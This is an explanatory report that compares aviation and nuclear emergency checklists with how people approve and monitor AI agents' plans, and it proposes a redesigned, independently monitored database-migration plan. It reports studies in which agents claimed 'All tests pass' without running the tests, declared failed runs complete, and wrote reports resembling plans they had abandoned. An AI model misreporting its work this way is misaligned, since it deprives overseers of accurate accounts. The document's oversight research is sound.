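The checklist for losing both engines assumed that the crew would have time to work through it. The Republic jet was at 35,000 feet when its engines failed, and it descended almost 23,000 feet before the crew restarted them. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of geese soon after take-off from New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines at less than 3,000 feet. The first officer started the dual-engine-failure checklist, which Airbus had written for failures above 20,000 feet. The crew had completed about a third of it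 when the captain landed on the Hudson River, about three and a half minutes after the collision. All 155 people on board survived.

A checklist of this kind has roughly the following structure (a simplified illustration, not an airline's own):

```
1  Try to restart the engines, method A
2  Try to restart the engines, method B
3  IF one engine restarts, go to the single-engine landing checklist
4  IF neither restarts, prepare to land or ditch
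```

If each restart method takes two minutes and preparing to land takes one, a crew starting from cruising height can complete the checklist in five minutes with time to spare. A crew with three and a half minutes that follows the lines in order will reach the water during method B, before preparing to land. If the checklist had a line between steps 1 and 2 reading "IF landing is imminent, go to step 4", the same crew would try method A, prepare to land and have half a minute left. Burian calls such a line an opt-out gate.

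Five years after the accident, none of the dual-engine-failure checklists that Burian reviewed had one, including the three for the A320.

| What the checklist contains | Number of checklists (of 11) |
|---|---|
| A direct route to the landing or ditching steps when the aircraft is low | 0 |
| An instruction to land as soon as possible or at the nearest suitable airport | 4 |
| Some steps for approach, landing or emergency landing | 5 |
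| Steps for ditching | 2 |
| Any mention of a fuel leak | 3 |
| An ending that assumes at least one engine has restarted | 4 |

The closest thing to a gate was an instruction in one checklist for pilots to complete as much of it as possible before starting the approach and landing checklists. Airlines revise checklists often, so some may have added gates since.

Burian points out that pilots consider a gate only when they reach it. If the aircraft is still high then, they will correctly read on, but a few minutes later, when they need to leave the restart attempts, they may be too busy to remember the option. Algorithmic flowcharts have the same fault, and reactor procedures deal with it through override steps. These steps require someone to keep watching for the condition, but in an airliner that has lost both engines, one pilot is flying and the other is reading the checklist.

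Burian also counted how often pilots would have to jump to another part of the checklist, or to another document, if they tried each restart method once and none worked. The totals ranged from one to eight. More jumps give pilots more chances to land on the wrong line. The checklists with one and two jumps look best on this measure, but they were short partly because they had no steps for a crew whose engines never restart.

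Some designers reduce jumping by putting everything the crew will need until landing into one checklist, an approach known as "get-in, stay-in". Fewer than half of the dual-engine-failure checklists followed this approach to any degree. Burian suggests that designers may not know of it or may fear that it makes checklists too long and handbooks too bulky.

Flight 1549 is clear evidence that the checklist did not suit the situation, but weak evidence that this did harm. The crew made the decision that mattered without help from the checklist, and Burian remarks that decisions may be simplest when time is short and options are few. A gate might matter more in a less obvious case, such as at 10,000 feet, where a crew could reasonably believe it still had time for another restart attempt.

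### What regulators advise

After the Detroit accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board asked the FAA to find out whether any way of presenting a checklist improved crew performance. Degani and Wiener report that the FAA then told its inspectors that smaller commercial operators should print procedures in "clear, concise, and legible form", but did not explain what that meant.

Britain produced more detailed advice. After a Viscount aircraft crashed near Uttoxeter in 1994, accident investigators recommended research into the best way to present emergency information to pilots. This led the UK Civil Aviation Authority to publish *Guidelines for the Design and Presentation of Emergency and Abnormal Checklist* (1997), which covers paper checklists and later included a tool for auditing them. The authority also published *Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic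 Checklists* (2000).

In *The Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use*, Nicholls and Leathley (2000) explain how they developed their advice on electronic checklists. They observed simulator training on three types of airliner and the use of normal checklists on commercial flights, searched incident databases and sent pilots a questionnaire. In a workshop, pilots and safety specialists went through each step of using a checklist, with prompts such as "not done" and "misunderstood" to help them think of what might go wrong. From these sources, Nicholls and Leathley collected more than 140 possible benefits and hazards. Over a third were hazards from poor system design, such as losing track of how much of the checklist is complete or marking an item done by accident.

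Some of the resulting advice is quite specific:

- If a sensor shows which engine is on fire, the line should name the right or left fire bottle, so the pilot does not have to remember which one to use.
- A question should ask for a comparison where possible. "Is there more smoke than before?" is easier to answer than "is there a lot of smoke?"
- The system should work out values such as the landing speed for the pilot.

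The guidance also warns that pilots may concentrate on the display so much that they miss other events in the cockpit. NASA's simulator studies of automatic checklists had raised the related concern that crews gather less information for themselves.

Nicholls and Leathley often found that two sound principles conflicted. Showing only the lines the crew needs reduces their workload, but showing all the options helps them understand the situation, and designers cannot foresee which details will matter. Fitting the whole checklist on one screen gives context but may make the letters too small. In such cases, Nicholls and Leathley set out the considerations and left the choice to the airline.

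Published research supported many of Nicholls and Leathley's recommendations on matters such as colour and lettering. They say that experiments were generally impracticable for studying how pilots interact with the system, including how they move between items or return to an earlier one, and that they relied largely on judgement there. They checked pilots' opinions against general principles instead of simply tallying them, but could not tell how many errors any recommendation would prevent.

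The UK Civil Aviation Authority withdrew both publications on 20 November 2026 and named no replacement in its notices. It had already warned that parts of them were out of date because of newer European regulations.

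## People who approve and monitor AI plans: direct evidence and what carries over

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, carries out a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many agents first list the steps they will take and wait for a person to approve them. Like a reactor operator or a pilot, the approver works under time pressure with a written procedure whose layout someone else chose. Researchers have begun to test how well people do this job, mostly with everyday errands and programming tasks, but they have seldom varied the plan's layout.

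### How agents present a plan

Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft, displays the agent's plan as a list of instructions in ordinary language. Users can edit the steps directly or type a comment and have the agent revise them (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Nothing runs until the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". A progress bar then tracks the steps, and the interface hides the details of each step once it is complete. This is much like a plain-text procedure with automatic placekeeping. Writing the plan as a short program would have allowed more complicated plans but made them harder for users to understand.

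Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it can read a project's files but normally cannot edit them until the user approves the plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns of an exception for some sessions in which the user can bypass permissions. According to the handbook, a plan is ready for approval when it identifies the intended outcome and what is excluded, the inputs, every file or system that will change, the steps in order, the decisions left to a person, a test or other evidence for each important result, any effects outside the project, and a way to undo the changes.

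Plans do not always meet that standard. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that the plan files developers keep alongside their code in public software projects most often cover the steps, the files involved and the testing. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) reports how much of the expected planning information three coding agents covered, averaged over six language models.

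| Share of expected information covered | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to make the change | 79.7% | 65.6% | 43.8% |
| How to make it | 64.5% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| Constraints and checks | 41.6% | 37.1% | 24.8% |

All three agents were weakest on the information an approver would need to tell whether the work had gone wrong. The turbine-trip procedure at Three Mile Island had a similar gap.

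### Whether reviewers catch a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an agent to complete six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent produced a numbered plan for each task and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plan before it ran, and the rest had to use it unchanged. Independently of that, about half could check and correct each action during the run. All participants reported whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome.

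The table covers the people who could not edit. The range in the third column comes from the two groups of these people, and the last column shows how often the task succeeded when nobody intervened.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% |
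| Changing an alarm | Good | 94–97% | 95% |
| Return flights | Good | 84–87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Participants trusted the currency plan, which always failed, about as much as the flight plan, which almost always worked. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both exchanges in the same main step. The agent performed only one action per step, a rule the tutorial had covered, so it left one exchange out. A reader who checked only that the plan mentioned everything the user asked for would have found nothing missing.

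The other two flawed plans are weaker evidence of poor judgement. He, Demartini and Gadiraju counted trust in any imperfect plan as misplaced, but the credit card plan led to the correct result 78 per cent of the time, so most people who trusted it were right about the outcome.

Editing did not help much. It raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, and the task then succeeded in 10 to 13 per cent of cases. Editing also made three good plans worse, lowering their average scores from the maximum of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

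The plan for the Japan trip was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People could not catch this error by reading the plan, because it happened during execution. When people could check each action, the success rate rose from 6 to 23 per cent. This was the only task in which checking actions made a significant difference to the result. People involved in both planning and execution reported a higher workload.

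The study used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Current agents produce better plans, so approvers should see fewer bad ones, but they may also become less watchful. All the flawed plans were in the tasks that people considered riskier, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of risk and plan quality.

More advanced editing tools may not help people repair AI plans. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew plans as graphs, with a box for each subtask and lines showing which results feed into which. Thirteen people at an industrial research lab repaired plans, some of which contained deliberate errors. With the basic tools, they could edit boxes or request a new plan. The advanced tools also let them split and merge boxes or have the model revise one part. They produced slightly better plans with the basic tools.

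Ten of the 13 participants preferred to inspect the plan thoroughly before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures as a guide. Participants checked less carefully as the sessions, which lasted 70 to 171 minutes, went on. Tired participants began accepting plausible results that they would have examined earlier.

Revising a plan can also introduce new errors. When He, Kim and colleagues had a model rewrite a whole plan in response to a comment on one part, up to about 3 per cent of the other steps changed. When the model could rewrite only the selected part, the other steps stayed the same, but the revised plans led to the right answer on arithmetic tasks 55 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for complete rewrites. An approver who asks for one correction therefore needs to check the rest of the plan again, which would be easier if the display marked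 every change.

In a laboratory study of another planning tool, *Cocoa* (2024), people accepted most of the agent's proposed steps unchanged. They completed 86 steps and made 28 edits, 12 additions and 4 deletions. The steps may have been good enough, so this does not show that people were careless.

### Layouts for checking finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, come closest to testing layout. They did not test plans before approval, but instead gave people an agent's finished answer with a summary of how it got there, and asked whether the answer was right. Twelve employees of a large technology company used three kinds of summary:

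| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 427 s |
| Paragraph with links to the evidence | 52% | 294 s |
| List of requirements met and assumptions made | 65% | 542 s |

The flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined in order, unlike an algorithmic chart of yes-or-no decisions. The most common reason people gave for accepting wrong answers was that the process seemed reasonable. One person wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The list of requirements drew attention to what the user had asked for, such as a train on a Friday, and to choices the agent had made without asking. But each layout had its own tasks, only two of them with wrong answers, so the difference could be due to the tasks.

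The researchers then built a fuller display that linked each requirement to its evidence and marked it with a green tick, a question mark or a red cross. Twelve other people used both this display and the ordinary one. They judged 77 per cent of answers correctly with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary one, which is no meaningful improvement. When they recognised a wrong answer, they did so faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one.

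The ticks came from the agent's own record, so the display showed a tick even when the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement. On a Boeing 777, by contrast, sensors turn the lines for sensed items green. NASA's study of automatic sensing suggested that even these green lines may discourage crews from checking for themselves. A tick based on the agent's record carries the same risk without the sensor's accuracy.

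People may also prefer a layout without making fewer mistakes with it. Six participants in *VeriPlan* (2025) said a plan drawn as a mind map was easier to understand than a "wall of text", but this does not show that they found more errors with it.

### Approving actions and watching the run

Many agents also ask permission for particular actions while carrying out an approved plan. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. The rate was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that was not significant.

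Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led people both to hear of more problems and to approve more carelessly. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action.

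Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved four of the more dangerous types of action without looking. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show which habit causes the other, but it suggests that people check better when they have something concrete to compare.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, but with code rather than plans. Each of 36 people used a coding agent on six small programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a subtle error that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

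Participants readily recognised errors that made a check fail, but they corrected only 28 of the 71 silent errors, which made no check fail. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who found the error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not. Beginners corrected 17 per cent of silent errors and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

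The added watchfulness after a failed check may fade quickly. People corrected a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after the failed check, and in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups were small, and having already seen a failed check made no difference overall.

Many developers read the agent's report at the end instead of watching every action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the automatic logs of 5,851 real coding sessions and found that, on average, a report mentioned about 9 per cent of the agent's actions. A short report has to leave out most of a long log, but false claims are more troubling. In one session, the report ended with "All tests pass", but the log showed that the agent had only searched the test files and never run the tests.

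Agents also dropped about 28 per cent of the steps in their plans on average. This was not necessarily a fault, as developers were no more likely to correct an agent's work when it had departed further from its plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. An approver who compares the report with the plan would therefore find that they agree when a check is most needed. These departures were measured only roughly, using six broad types of action such as reading and writing.

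*CURA* (2026) found a similar problem with an agent that operates a desktop computer. Of 71 failed runs, 64 ended with the agent claiming the task was complete, and none ended with it declaring failure. A separate monitor, which used records of the agent's behaviour instead of its claims, warned of failure a median of 31 steps ahead. Earlier research that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite found that a model's stated reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its answer, which is another reason not to treat a model's account as a reliable record of its actions.

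### What carries over from emergency procedures

Many people write, test and train with an emergency procedure before a crew needs it, and NRC inspectors still found numerous faults. An agent's plan is new each time, and the approver may be the only person who reviews it. Approving a plan is therefore more like Eytchison's job of searching the Three Mile Island procedures for omissions than like an operator's job.

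After approval, the agent carries out the plan itself, so much of the evidence on layout has little to do with approval. Clear type, indented branches and boxes round the current line help people follow steps in order. The agent may still drop steps, but clearer type will not prevent that. Findings about people skipping lines and losing their place are more useful for the person monitoring the agent, who needs to know which steps it has completed, which it has dropped and what it is doing now.

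The closest parallel from aviation is the Delft checklist that carried out the steps itself and left its users wanting more feedback. Magentic-UI collapses finished steps. This reduces clutter but partly recreates a weakness of the Airbus display, which also hides finished steps.

Pilots rarely use an emergency checklist on a passenger flight, but a developer may approve an agent's actions many times a day. The habits that Wu and colleagues report are more like those Degani and Wiener saw on routine airline flights, where some pilots answered checklist items without looking at them. Researchers would see little of this behavior in training simulators, because the crews know that something is about to go wrong.

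An approver's knowledge matters for the same reason an operator's does. In the simulator studies, crews that understood the steps, rather than only following them, coped better when a procedure did not fit the situation. Someone who knows little about databases can understand every sentence of a plan for moving one and still be unable to tell what is missing.

Most agents' plans are event-based. The agent assumes that the files, accounts and servers are in a certain state, then lists the steps for that case. If the assumption is wrong, the steps may still appear to work, as the crew's actions did at Three Mile Island. Nuclear designers responded by adding critical safety functions that someone monitors regardless of the diagnosis. An agent's plan could likewise include limits that someone monitors regardless of what the agent assumed.

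### A database migration, planned two ways

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move 2.4 million customer records from an old database to a new one. In this invented example, the agent proposes a plan of the usual kind:

```
1  Back up the old database
2  Create the customer tables in the new database
3  Copy the customer records
4  Verify that the copy succeeded
5  Point the website at the new database
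6  Delete the old database
```

The plan could permanently lose data, even though each step is sensible and the order seems logical. The copy takes two hours, and the website stays open to customers. If a customer changes their address after the agent has copied their record, the new database will have the old address. Step 4 does not define success. If the agent only counts the records, it will find the same number in both databases, because changing an address does not add a record. Step 6 then deletes the only copy of the new address. The backup cannot restore the new address because the agent made the backup before the change.

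In the redesigned plan, each step has a purpose, an expected result and a response if that result does not appear. A checksum is a short code calculated from a record's contents, so records with different checksums have different contents.

| Step and purpose | Expected result | If not obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block changes to customer details, so that no record changes during the copy | No changes to the old database for five minutes | Find the source of the changes. Do not start copying |
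| 2. Back up the old database and restore the backup on a spare server, to prove that there is a way back | The restored database opens and matches the old one | Make a new backup. Do not continue without one that works |
| 3. Create the new tables and copy the records, so that the new database has every customer | No rejected records | Stop and show the approver the rejected records |
| 4. Compare the two databases, to find missing or altered records | The same number of records, with matching checksums | Copy the differing records again. If any still differ, allow changes to the old database and stop |
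| 5. Point the website at the new database with changes still blocked, to test it while going back is safe | A test customer can log in and see the correct details | Point the website back at the old database, allow changes and stop |
| 6. Allow changes again, to return the shop to normal | The website's error rate stays normal for an hour | Block changes and call the approver. Going back now would lose customers' new changes |

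Deleting the old database is no longer part of the plan. The agent would need a separate approval for that a month later.

The plan also has limits, which a separate program monitors through its own access to the databases, regardless of what the agent reports or which step it is following. The limits are ranked by priority, as in the nuclear status trees.

| Priority | Limit | Response if broken |
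|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old database does not lose any records | Remove the agent's access to it |
| 2 | Customer data goes only to the new database and the spare server | Cut the connection |
| 3 | Changes stay blocked for no more than three hours | Stop the plan, point the website at the old database and allow changes |

The third limit has to end when step 6 begins. After that, going back to the old database would lose any changes customers had made in the new one, and the limit would contradict step 6. The IAEA warned of the same kind of contradiction between event-based and safety-function procedures.

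Suppose the shop's phone app can still change addresses after step 1 because it connects to the database by a different route. If a change arrives during the five-minute test, the agent will not start copying. If the first change arrives later, while the copy is running, the checksums in step 4 will differ. Either way, the plan's checks detect the problem even if the approver never thought of the phone app.

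If the agent instead mistakes the old database for a spare one and starts clearing it, the first limit will cut off its access after the first loss, regardless of what the agent believes it is doing. A few records may be lost, but the backup will have them if the agent has completed step 2.

Each change to the plan rests on a different amount of evidence:

| Change | Finding behind it | Tested or inferred |
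|---|---|---|
| Purpose beside each step | Reactor crews who knew a step's purpose recognised when its wording did not suit the plant, and single-question flowcharts tend to hide such reasons | Inferred. None of these studies compared the same plan with and without purposes |
| Expected result | Dissanayake and colleagues found that people noticed errors when a check failed but missed most silent ones | Tested with code, inferred for plans |
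| Response if not obtained | Two-column reactor procedures provide one, and agents' plans cover constraints and checks poorly | Inferred. The column's own effect on errors is unknown even in reactors |
| Limits watched throughout | Symptom-based procedures limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis, and the monitor in *CURA* gave early warning of failure | Monitoring from outside tested with one agent, ranked limits inferred |
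| Completion confirmed by independent readings | Agents claimed success after failing, and reports included tests that had not run | Problem measured, remedy inferred |

For the last change, the separate program would count the records and calculate the checksums itself, and step 4 would turn green only when its results matched, not when the agent said it had verified the copy. This makes the tick more like a sensed item on an aircraft and less like the ticks that made people overconfident in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

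Even so, a plan could be wrong when every item is ticked correctly. Suppose the agent copies from an out-of-date duplicate of the customer database that the shop keeps for testing. The duplicate receives no changes, its backup works and every checksum matches, but the new database is missing a month of customers. The checks all compare the copy with its source, so they cannot show that the source is wrong. Similarly, a crew in NASA's simulated engine shutdown could complete every line correctly for the wrong engine.

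To catch this, somebody has to check something outside the plan. Before step 6, for example, the approver could find a customer in the shop's payment system who registered that morning, then look up the name in the new database. The approver would have to do this personally, because a button marked "confirmed" would lead to the same unthinking approval that developers already describe. This remedy is also an inference.

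The redesign takes much longer to read than the six-line list, and tired people check less. The extra reading would probably not be worthwhile for a small change that the user can easily undo. But 65 per cent of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, so a longer form might be acceptable in those cases.

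A fuller plan could also be more persuasive without being better. If the agent fills in the purposes and expected results itself, it will base them on the same assumptions as the steps. An approver who sees a completed table may assume someone has considered every possibility, much as the linked requirements and green ticks raised people's confidence in wrong answers. The shop could reduce this risk by having a person or a separate program set the limits and tests before the agent starts.

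To test whether the redesign helps, researchers could give database administrators the same migration plans in both layouts, some with faults such as the early deletion or the wrong source, and count the faults they found with each layout. The trial would also need some sound plans, because He, Demartini and Gadiraju found that people made good plans worse by editing them. It should also include plans whose expected results are wrong, since these are the cases in which the longer layout could do harm.
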